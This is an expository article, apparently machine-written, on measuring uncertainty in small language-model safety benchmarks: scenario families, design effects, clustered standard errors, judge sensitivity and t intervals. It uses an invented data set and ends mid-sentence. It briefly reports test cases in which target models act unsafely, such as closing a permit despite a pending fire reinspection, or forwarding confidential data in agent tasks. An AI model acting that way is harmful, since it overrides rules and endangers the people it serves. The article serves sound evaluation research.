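# Family-level uncertainty and judge sensitivity in small language-model safety benchmarks

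## What a small safety benchmark measures and what can vary

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test situations, called scenarios, that researchers use to measure how often a language model behaves unsafely, according to a written definition. The model being tested is the target model. A scenario might be a request for help with a crime or a simulated office task in which a shortcut would break a rule. Grading every answer by hand is slow, so many evaluators use an automated judge, usually a second language model. The main result is the violation rate, the share of scenarios in which the judge finds a violation.

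In small benchmarks, that rate is less certain than it looks for two reasons. The scenarios often come in families that share a template, story or source, and a target model that fails one scenario will often fail others in the same family. The rate also depends on the judge, and a different judge could have produced a different rate from the same answers.

### From scenario to violation rate

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows each step. The target model plays an assistant that handles building permits. According to a summary in its files, all inspections passed, but the source records show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. A second language model plays an impatient user and presses for progress over three turns. In the third turn, the target model calls the tool that closes the permit. The judge then reads the full record,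 including the tool calls, applies criteria specific to that scenario, and gives the episode a single label, "unsafe". The rate is the share of episodes with that label. Jia and colleagues call it the attack success rate, and it averaged 47.1% across 12 target models.

Reducing a transcript to a label discards a lot of detail. In a case study on deception in conversation, the audit pipeline *ASSERT* (2026) has the judge score each transcript on ten criteria and records a violation if the target model broke any applicable one, so a transcript with one lapse counts the same as one with seven. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detail. Its judge grades severity from 0 to 4, and the paper reports the share of worst grades separately because a good average can hide severe failures. The simplest case, one yes-or-no verdict per scenario, is enough to show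 both of the problems above.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose a researcher could draw a fresh set of scenarios many times over, always the same number, and recompute the violation rate each time. The rates would scatter. The standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter, and the researcher has to estimate it from the one set in hand. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for $n$ independent yes-or-no scores with an observed rate $\hat p$, and the 95% confidence interval that follows from it:

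$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

A rate of 50% on 100 unrelated scenarios has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving its width takes 400 scenarios.

The "95%" describes the procedure over repeated use: if many researchers each drew their own scenarios and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies inside one particular interval, although readers commonly take it that way. The share of intervals that actually contain the true rate is called coverage, and it can be lower than 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured coverage by simulating benchmark results from known true rates. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained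 the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula also has a defect that matters for safety work. If the judge finds no violations, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which wrongly implies that a few dozen answers can leave no uncertainty about the true rate.

### Why the sets are small and come in families

Widely used sets of harmful requests contain a few hundred items. AdvBench has 520 and HarmBench has 400. More specialised tests are often smaller, which Bowyer and colleagues attribute mainly to cost. They give the example of a set of 510 legal contracts with expert labels, which cost an estimated $2 million to build. Running a test also costs money. Jia and colleagues needed 25,728 multi-turn episodes to put their scenarios to 12 target models in two versions each. Gautam and colleagues validated their audit tool on one pack of eight scenarios, because separating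 the pack's effect from everything else would have taken many more packs and runs than their computing budget allowed.

Writing variants stretches each expensive setting further. It also permits controlled comparisons, and the clearest example is a benchmark on rental scams by Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*. Each of its 20 families fixes a property, an organisation, a contact person, the official records, the application procedure and the risky step that the user is about to take. Xu and colleagues then vary two things within the family:

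- the structural condition, which has five values: the deal is legitimate, the contact lacks the authority they claim, the contact has no control over this particular property, the evidence is insufficient, or the payment or documents would go to an unauthorised destination;
- the surface condition, which has three: openly suspicious wording, neutral wording, or polished and reassuring wording.

That makes 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, stepped in to protect the user in 32.5% of the scams with suspicious wording and 17.5% of those with neutral wording. The underlying facts are the same in both groups, so the difference comes from the wording. If the two groups had used unrelated stories, some of the difference might have come from the stories.

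The price is that 300 cases rest on 20 rental settings. (Xu and colleagues have no judge to worry about, since a fixed rule compares the target model's structured answers with a hidden key. Their benchmark has the family problem in isolation.)

Families can be much looser than this. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, each family corresponds to one of 16 kinds of risk. Human experts wrote seven scenarios for each family, a language model expanded them into 100 candidates, and filtering left 60. With the original seven, that makes 67 per family and 1,072 in all. Scenarios in a family share a failure mechanism and a style of pressure, but not necessarily a story. Papers also use different terms for families. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by agents at work, has 97 "scenarios", each of which is a family of two variants.

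### These scenarios, or others like them

A violation rate can estimate how the target model does on these scenarios or how it would do on others of the same kind. The best estimate may be the same number in both cases, but the margin of error is different. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. The same distinction applies to violation rates.

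Miller's notation shows where the two margins part. Write the score on scenario $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the rate at which the target model would violate in that scenario if it answered again and again, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the one answer it gave, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. For independent scenarios, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

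The first term reflects how much scenarios differ from one another, and the second reflects random variation between answers to the same scenario. An evaluator who cares only about these scenarios can drop the first term, but one who wants to generalise has to keep it. In Miller's example, the $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Collecting many answers to every question can then remove at most two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it. If the target model and the judge always give the same output for the same input, the rate for this benchmark has no sampling error, but the rate for similar scenarios is still uncertain.

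NIST's *New Report*, a page that summarises the publication, shows the practical effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy come out wider than intervals for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark itself without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. The familiar standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt n$, is valid for generalized accuracy when items are independent and too large for benchmark accuracy. (The publication's main proposal, a family of mixed models, can narrow the generalized interval at the price of more assumptions.)

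When a benchmark groups its items into families, "others of the same kind" could mean new variants of the same stories or new stories. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), a paper on the same problem in economics, explains that standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups can both be correct, but for different quantities. The adjusted version assumes that the population of interest contains groups beyond those in the sample. If a company has exactly eight prohibited uses and writes one family for each, the differences between families are facts about its policy and add no sampling error. If the eight families are examples of a wider danger, those differences may be the largest source of error.

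Most published safety claims seem to extend beyond the items tested. Hardly anyone who reads a result on 20 fictional rental listings cares about those particular listings. But benchmark authors write the families they think of rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible families. Miller acknowledges this by calling his population of questions hypothetical. Xu and colleagues resample whole families to compute their intervals, and warn against reading those intervals as guarantees about deployment. I agree, and think any such interval describes what might happen with more families of the sort the same authors write.

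### Two meanings of a "family-level interval"

A family-level interval can mean an interval for the overall violation rate that treats families as the sampling unit, or an interval for the rate within a single family. Xu and colleagues report intervals of the first type, whose precision depends heavily on the number of families, in their case 20. The second type would apply to a result such as Jia and colleagues' finding that the rate of unsafe behaviour exceeds 60% in scenarios where context misleads the target model. Those scenarios form one of their 16 families, and the precision of the estimate depends on the 67 scenarios in that family.

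Confusing the two can lead to serious errors in a small benchmark. Eight families of five scenarios might give a rough estimate of the overall rate, but an interval for one family is based on only five verdicts.

### An invented data set

The invented data set below has that shape, with 8 families of 5 scenarios, 40 in all. Two invented target models, X and Y, answer each scenario once. Judges A, B and C are judge configurations, each consisting of a judge model and its instructions, rubric and settings. All three label the same answers from model X, and only A and B label those from model Y. Each cell shows the number of violations out of five.

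| Target model and judge | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | Total | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, judge A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| X, judge B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| X, judge C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Y, judge A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Y, judge B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 21 of 40 | 52.5% |

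Take the 30% for model X under judge A and consider what could have made it a different number.

The benchmark could have used different families. F1 and F2 account for nine of the twelve violations, and four families have none. Another team testing for the same danger might not have thought of the stories behind F1 and F2.

The scenarios within the families could also have been different. F7 has two violations in five scenarios, but five other variants of its story might have produced one or four. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when an evaluator can safely stop collecting data, describes most evaluation data as nested in this way, with responses inside items, items inside tasks and tasks inside broader domains.

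A repeat run could have changed some answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance affects word choice). The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely next word, 5% to 12% changed across seeds. Some of those changes came from the judge, which can also give a different verdict when it rereads the same answer. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall rate, but less reliably when there are few scenarios. On the eight-scenario pack of Gautam and colleagues, a single run of a safety-trained model typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale.

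Repeat runs need to be set up so that cached replies aren't mistaken for consistent judging. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) sent the same material to judges several times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because an intermediary service had stored the first reply and was returning it again.

Finally, the judge configuration could have been different, even with the same judge model. Judge sensitivity is how much a reported result changes when the judge configuration changes. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* by writing 12 judge prompts that share one definition of harm and differ only in structure, framing and wording. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because a new scoring rule or sampling protocol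 can change the rate while the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims that one system is safer than another compare rates that do not measure the same thing.

In the invented data, using the same judge for both target models still does not settle which is safer, because judge A scores model Y 10 points below model X and judge B scores it 7.5 points above.

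## How related scenarios reduce the information in a benchmark

For now, we accept judge A's verdicts on model X. In the invented data, judge A finds violations in 12 of 40 scenarios, or 30%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/40}$, or 7.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 16% to 44%.

That calculation wrongly treats the 40 verdicts as independent evidence. If we pick one of the twelve violations at random, and then another scenario from the same family, the second is also a violation 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the benchmark as a whole. Once we know that model X failed one variant of the F1 story, we learn little from the other four.

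### The variance of an average when scenarios are related

Suppose a benchmark has $G$ families of $m$ scenarios each, so that $n = Gm$, and every score has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. Scenarios from different families have zero covariance if the families are independent of one another. Two scenarios from the same family have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Each family contributes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, which for a family of five means 5 and 20. Therefore

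$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{Gm\,\sigma^2 + Gm(m-1)\,\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Statisticians call $\rho$ the intraclass correlation, and it is also the share of the variance that lies between families. If each score is the sum of a family part with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and a remainder with variance $\sigma_w^2$, two scenarios in one family share only the family part, so $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. Survey researchers call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent scenarios that would give the same precision.

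The design effect rises from 1 when $\rho$ is 0, where no information is lost, to $m$ when $\rho$ is 1, where eight families of five scenarios carry only as much information as eight scenarios. Weak correlations still matter when families are large. For safety prompts written from templates with a $\rho$ of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. A design effect of 3.4 leaves an effective sample of 29% of the nominal one. None of the nine public documents Kaur reviewed, in which AI developers disclose safety results, reported how strongly the prompts depended on one another.

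The formula also implies that, as $m$ grows with the number of families fixed, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of $G/\rho$. For model X under judge A, $\rho$ is 0.62, so eight families can never provide more information than about 13 independent scenarios, however many variants each family contains.

### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists developed clustered standard errors for data of this kind, and Miller brought them to language-model evaluation in 2024. The method needs no separate estimate of $\rho$. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of scenarios in the same family:

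$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{f}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{i,f}-\hat p)(s_{j,f}-\hat p)}.$$

If scenarios in a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. To compute the squared standard error by hand, it is easier to add up the deviations within each family, square each family's total, sum the squares and divide by $n^2$.

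At the overall rate of 30%, a family of five would have 1.5 violations. For model X under judge A, F1 has 3.5 more than that, F2 has 2.5 more, F7 has 0.5 more, F3 has 0.5 fewer, and the four families with no violations each have 1.5 fewer. The squares add up to 28. Dividing by $40^2$ gives a variance of 0.0175 and a standard error of 13.2 points. With few families this is too small on average, because the calculation measures deviations from the sample's own mean. A common correction multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7, which gives 0.0200 and a standard error of 14.1 points. (When families are equal in size there is a shortcut. The eight family rates have a standard deviation of 40 points, and $40/\sqrt{8}$ is 14.1.)

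The clustered variance is 3.8 times the independent one, so the 40 scenarios carry about as much information as 10.5 unrelated ones. The 95% interval now runs from about 2% to 58%. This is probably still too narrow because there are only eight families, as the next section explains.

It is also possible to estimate $\rho$ first and work from the design effect. One-way analysis of variance compares the variation between families with the variation inside them. The mean square between families is $m$ times the variance of the family rates, or $5 \times 0.16 = 0.80$. The mean square within families is the leftover sum of squares, 2.8, divided by $40 - 8 = 32$ degrees of freedom, or 0.0875. Then

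$$\hat\rho = \frac{0.80 - 0.0875}{0.80 + 4 \times 0.0875} = 0.62,$$

and the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.62$, or about 3.5, for an effective sample of 11.5.

The two routes disagree slightly (3.8 against 3.5) because they use different estimates of the total variance of a single score. Both put the variance of the violation rate at 0.0200. The clustered calculation divides this by $0.21/40$, using $\hat p(1-\hat p) = 0.21$ as the total variance. Analysis of variance estimates the total variance at 0.23, so it divides by $0.23/40$. Its estimate is higher because it corrects for the sample average moving with the families sampled, which makes the scores look less spread out than they are. On average, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ falls short of the true variance by exactly the variance of $\hat p$, and $0.21 + 0.02 = 0.23$. Both routes give a standard error of 14.1 points.

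The choice of method can matter more when the data are less regular. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares the clustered formula with a statistical model that has one random effect per family and therefore a single $\rho$ for the whole benchmark. The two methods match when every family has the same internal correlation. If some families contain near-copies and others contain loosely related scenarios, the clustered formula still targets the right variance, while the model's $\rho$ is an average over unlike families. A large disagreement between the two methods is a reason to examine each family separately.

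Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the questions provide roughly as much information as a thousand unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, which asks three or four questions per passage. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow.

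Some benchmarks are far more redundant than DROP. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generated many questions from each of a set of rules. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, and the design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark has an effective sample of about 130 questions. With this correlation taken into account, the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish the three leading models, which were within a point of each other.

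### Comparing two target models on the same families

A difference between two target models can be much more precise than either rate. Under judge A, model X has four more violations than model Y, a difference of 10 points. The clustered standard errors are 14.1 points for X and 10.0 for Y, and combining them as if the two results were unrelated gives 17.3 points for the difference. But both models answered the same scenarios and tend to fail in the same families. Miller recommends subtracting the scores scenario by scenario and applying the clustered formula to the differences. With the same 8/7 correction, that gives 5.3 points, because most of what makes F1 and F2 hard is common to both models and cancels. Zero is still just inside the 95% interval. (All of this holds judge A fixed.)

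A comparison between models depends on the intraclass correlation of their score differences, which can differ greatly from that of the scores themselves. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated this correlation for nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose 14 subjects average 859 questions each. The median was only 0.001, but because the groups are so large, the median design effect was still 1.88. For one pair it was 31.5 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. Some estimates were slightly negative, which can happen when $\rho$ is close to zero, and the paper's calculation sets those to zero.

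### Predicting the loss before running the test

The calculations so far require benchmark results, but a designer may want to know in advance how much information is lost by writing ten variants of each of ten stories instead of one version of each of a hundred. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests whether a pilot or earlier results can predict this loss. It uses three capability benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in software repair. The same arithmetic applies to safety scenarios, but the correlations found in these benchmarks should not be assumed to hold for them.

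GSM-Symbolic is a set of templates made from school arithmetic questions, and each template produces many problems with different names and numbers. Qiu used 250 templates derived from 100 original questions, with 20 variants per template, and had a small mathematics model attempt every problem 64 times. Qiu then used the stored answers to simulate the evaluation 1,000 times for each layout, drawing and scoring 100 problems each time. The layouts differed only in how many templates the 100 problems came from, and the mix of difficulty stayed fixed.

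| Layout of 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Increase in standard deviation, simple formula | Increase, with finite-pool corrections | Increase measured on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | – | – | – |
| 50 templates × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 1.32 times | 1.50 times | 1.51 times |
| 20 templates × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 1.99 times | 2.45 times | 2.45 times |
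| 10 templates × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 2.77 times | 3.49 times | 3.52 times |

The score has a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 points with a hundred. The ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide in every layout. That is wider than necessary for a hundred templates, but with ten the interval misses the true score about half the time, and an evaluator who saw only the interval would not know this.

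The last three columns come from a test of whether the increase in standard deviation can be predicted from a pilot sample. Qiu estimated $\rho$ on templates from 15 of the original questions, used it to predict the increase, and compared the prediction with the increase measured on templates from the other 85. This was repeated for 20 random splits. The median pilot $\rho$ was 0.74. For ten templates, the simple formula, the square root of the design effect, gives $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} = 2.77$, well below the measured 3.52.

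The shortfall comes from the hundred-template layout used as the baseline. It draws 40 of the 85 available templates at one level of difficulty and 30 of 40 at another, so repeated draws overlap heavily and their scores vary less than they would with an endless supply. Survey statisticians allow for this with finite-population corrections. For a draw of $t$ sources out of $T$, and $V$ problems out of the $N$ in each source, a simplified version of Qiu's formula is

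$$\mathrm{Var} = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t} + \left(1-\frac{V}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tV}.$$

With these corrections, the median prediction is almost exact, although errors on individual splits ranged from −13% to +16%. The corrections suit Qiu's target, the score on the whole pool of problems. A safety evaluator who treats the families as examples of a wider danger should omit the corrections, because the target is not limited to a finite pool.

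SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Many developers have published their results task by task, so the pilot needed no new runs. Qiu took 129 submissions, estimated $\rho$ from 10 of them and checked the predictions on the other 119. Results on tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated, with a $\rho$ near 0.04, but taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks therefore gave about as much information as 26 random ones. The predicted increase in standard deviation was a factor of 1.27, and the median measured increase was a factor of 1.25. Estimating $\rho$ from three earlier submissions predicted the increase nearly as well as using ten.

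Leaving out the finite-pool corrections made the SWE-bench predictions 25% to 35% too high. One layout, with five tasks from each of eight repositories, was slightly more precise than random selection. Only ten repositories had enough tasks to qualify, so this layout included most of them.

These are predictions for a typical submission. Individual values of $\rho$ mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. Qiu cautions that neither benchmark shows that a $\rho$ estimated on one model can be used to plan the evaluation of another.

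A pilot can also be used after the test to correct the interval. Qiu widened the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(V-1)\hat\rho}$, with $\hat\rho$ estimated from the pilot. For ten templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic layouts and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The correction worked even when all 40 tasks came from one repository, where the evaluated data contain no information about how repositories differ.

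The widened interval did not work for pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot $\rho$ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 between splits, so 15 questions were probably too few to estimate it. Qiu could not rule out that the simple factor also omits something about the design. Some safety tests use the same kind of score, counting a violation if any of several attempts succeeds, so a widened interval for them needs its own validation.

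Qiu used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, as a control because its problems have no labelled sources. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and treated each group as a source. The formula fitted well, predicting an increase of 3.14 times against a measured 2.87, and widening the intervals raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the groups weren't sources, and the scores varied because each draw had a different mix of subjects and difficulties. When Qiu held the mix fixed, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The formula will fit any grouping that explains variance, so a good fit doesn't prove that the problems share sources. In a safety benchmark, a high $\rho$ for "families" that differ mainly in severity could mean only that severe scenarios get different answers from mild ones. An evaluator can hold the mix of severities fixed before estimating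 $\rho$.

### Which grouping to use

Benchmarks often have more than two levels. One source may produce several templates, each template may produce several scenarios, and the target model may answer each scenario in several runs. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new material should normally cluster at the highest level at which items share a source. This also accounts for dependence at every lower level, because the clustered formula adds up all the deviations in a family, however its scenarios and runs are related.

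Clustering at too low a level makes the standard error too small. Suppose model X, in the invented data, had answered each scenario ten times, in the same way each time. Treating the 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Clustering by scenario gives 7.2, and clustering by family gives 14.1. If F1 and F2 both came from one news story, their ten scenarios would form a single family, and the standard error would be 18.2 points.

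The most basic version of the mistake is counting repeated runs of one scenario as separate scenarios. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times. At temperature zero, the runs of each scenario were nearly identical. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the analysis uses one rate per scenario.

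Repeats of a task are correlated even when they aren't identical. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 44 office tasks in simulated email, calendar and document services. In 24 of the tasks an agent can do harm, for example by forwarding confidential data. A program, rather than a language-model judge, checks the final state of the databases. In a pilot with 40 tasks and 30 repeats of each, the intraclass correlation among repeats of a task was 0.48. In the main experiment, which had five repeats, Li and colleagues averaged the repeats of each task and treated the task as the unit. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 23% of the safety trials, with an interval from 8% to 40%. Treating its roughly 120 trials as independent would have given a narrower interval, from about 15% to 31%.

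The choice of unit can also change what the rate means. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But the developers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. That rate is closer to what matters in deployment, because users receive individual responses.

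Variants of one question need the same treatment as repeats. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) tests whether models simplify their answers when a user mentions a disability, and repeats each base question under many user profiles. Nearly half the variance in its main score lay between questions ($\rho$ = 0.45), so the paper computes its intervals by resampling whole questions. Xu and colleagues likewise keep all 15 variants of a rental-scam family together when they resample.

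It isn't always obvious in advance how much grouping cases at a higher level will matter. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single safety-relevant fact changes a model's judgement of an action as much as it changes the action the model takes. Their 300 pairs of safe and unsafe cases come from 43 template families. The main analysis treats each pair as the unit and groups repeated runs within it. They then repeated the analysis with template families as the unit, and again leaving out one family at a time. The main conclusions held, and the only effect to change sign was already close to zero. This may be because the outcome is a difference between two nearly identical cases, which could cancel much of what a template contributes, whereas a plain violation rate would not.

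The highest source that items share can be easy to miss. Qiu at first split the GSM-Symbolic templates into pilot and held-out sets separately at each level of difficulty. No template was in both sets, but templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the held-out set. Splitting by original question left the single-attempt results unchanged but made the pass@16 results worse. Safety benchmarks made by rewriting older prompts in new styles have the same structure, and each original prompt defines a family.

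If two people wrote all the families, each person's habits may well have influenced all the families they wrote. But two authors are too few to estimate how much authors differ, so the family remains the highest usable level for grouping scenarios.

### Whether to add families, variants or repeats

With $G$ families, $m$ scenarios per family and $R$ runs per scenario, the variance of the violation rate has three parts:

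$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{Gm} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{GmR}.$$

Uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from differences between scenario families, differences between scenarios within a family, and random variation in individual answers. Adding families reduces all three. Adding scenarios to existing families reduces only the last two, and repeating the same scenarios reduces only the random variation in answers.

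For model X under judge A, differences between families account for 0.0178 of the estimate's total variance of 0.0200. Even unlimited variants and repeats of the same eight stories would therefore reduce the standard error only from 14.1 to 13.3 points. The layouts below use the same invented data, with $\rho = 0.62$ and a total variance of 0.23 per response.

| Layout | Scenarios | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
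|---|---|---|---|
| 8 families × 5 | 40 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| 8 families × 10 | 80 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| 16 families × 5 | 80 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 families × 2 | 40 | 24.7 | 9.7 |
| 40 families × 1 | 40 | 40.0 | 7.6 |

Twenty families of two are slightly more precise than sixteen families of five, with half as many scenarios to run.

New families usually cost more to write than new variants, which changes the calculation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) derives the best number of runs per problem for a fixed budget in code evaluation, and the same algebra gives the best number of variants per family:

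$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new family}}{\text{cost of a variant}}}.$$

If a family costs ten times as much as a variant, the best number of variants per family is two or three at a $\rho$ of 0.62, and about 15 at a $\rho$ of 0.04. Precision changes slowly near the optimum. In the invented example, moving from five variants per family to three at the same total cost reduces the variance by only about 7%. Variants also have uses that the formula doesn't include, such as comparing wordings under controlled conditions and producing estimates for single families.

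Repeating scenarios is useful when answers to the same scenario vary a lot, but the benefit of further repeats shrinks quickly. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. At the correlation that Li and colleagues measured, 40 tasks with five repeats each provide as much information as about 68 independent trials. Thirty repeats each require six times as many runs but raise that figure only to about 80. If the number of runs is limited but the number of scenarios is not, one run per scenario is best.

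Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeating each question. Miller shows that on a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to zero turns every question into one the model always gets right or always gets wrong. This removes the random variation in answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is unchanged and further repeats cannot reduce it.

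A sensible order is therefore to add families for as long as someone can write new ones, then to add variants if a pilot shows a low $\rho$, and to add repeats last, unless the question is how often a particular scenario fails. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar order on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Its budget rule adds questions first, because they account for most of the variance, and turns to different wordings of the prompt only when the questions run out. (MMLU needs no judge. Where there is one, second judges and human labels compete for the same money, which a later section covers.)

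Qiu recommends that a pilot include several problems from each of at least 15 sources, because smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions. A benchmark with eight families falls short of that even if all of it is used as the pilot, so its $\rho$ of 0.62 is a rough estimate.

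## Confidence intervals when there are few families

For model X under judge A in the invented data, the interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors either side of 30% runs from 2.3% to 57.7%. The multiplier of 1.96 would be right if we knew the standard error, but we estimated it from only eight numbers, the violation rates of the eight families. Ignoring families is worse. With ten templates, the coverage of Qiu's ordinary intervals fell to 51%. But an interval that accounts for families can still miss the true rate too often when there are only 5 to 30 of them.

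### Why the clustered standard error is unreliable

With equal families, the 8/7 correction in the previous section removes the bias in the clustered variance but doesn't reduce its noise. F1 contributes 12.25 of the 28 units of squared deviation behind the standard error of 14.1 points. Without F1, the other seven families would give a standard error of 11.5 points. The table shows how noisy the estimated standard error is in the convenient case where family rates follow a normal distribution. The third column gives the range that contains 95% of standard errors estimated from repeated samples of families, as a multiple of the true value.

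| Families | Coverage of the estimate ± 1.96 corrected standard errors | Range of the estimated standard error | Multiplier needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.8% | 0.35 to 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 90.9% | 0.49 to 1.51 | 2.36 |
| 20 | 93.5% | 0.68 to 1.31 | 2.09 |
| 30 | 94.0% | 0.74 to 1.26 | 2.05 |

Real family rates are rarely close to normally distributed. In a safety benchmark, many families often have no violations and a few have many, so the estimated rate and its standard error tend to be too low together or too high together. For example, dropping F1 lowers both model X's rate, from 30% to 20%, and its standard error. A benchmark that happens to miss the dangerous stories therefore gives a low rate with a narrow interval, and the true rate is more likely to lie above the interval than below it.

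### The t interval, and a better scale for it

The simplest repair is to replace 1.96 with the multiplier in the last column, which comes from Student's t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. (Eight deviations from their own average must add up to zero, so only seven are free to vary.) For equal families, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the violation rate in each family.
2. Divide the standard deviation of those rates by $\sqrt{G}$.
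3. Go $t_{G-1}$ of these standard errors either side of the average.

With $t_7 = 2.365$, the interval for model X runs from −3.4% to 63.4%. The method assumes that the families are independent draws and that their average is roughly normally distributed. The negative lower limit shows that the normality assumption is doubtful.

Cutting the interval off at zero would leave a lower limit of 0%, which is impossible because model X has already committed violations. It is better to compute the interval on a scale with no boundaries and convert it back. The usual choice is the logit, the logarithm of the odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. On that scale the standard error is approximately

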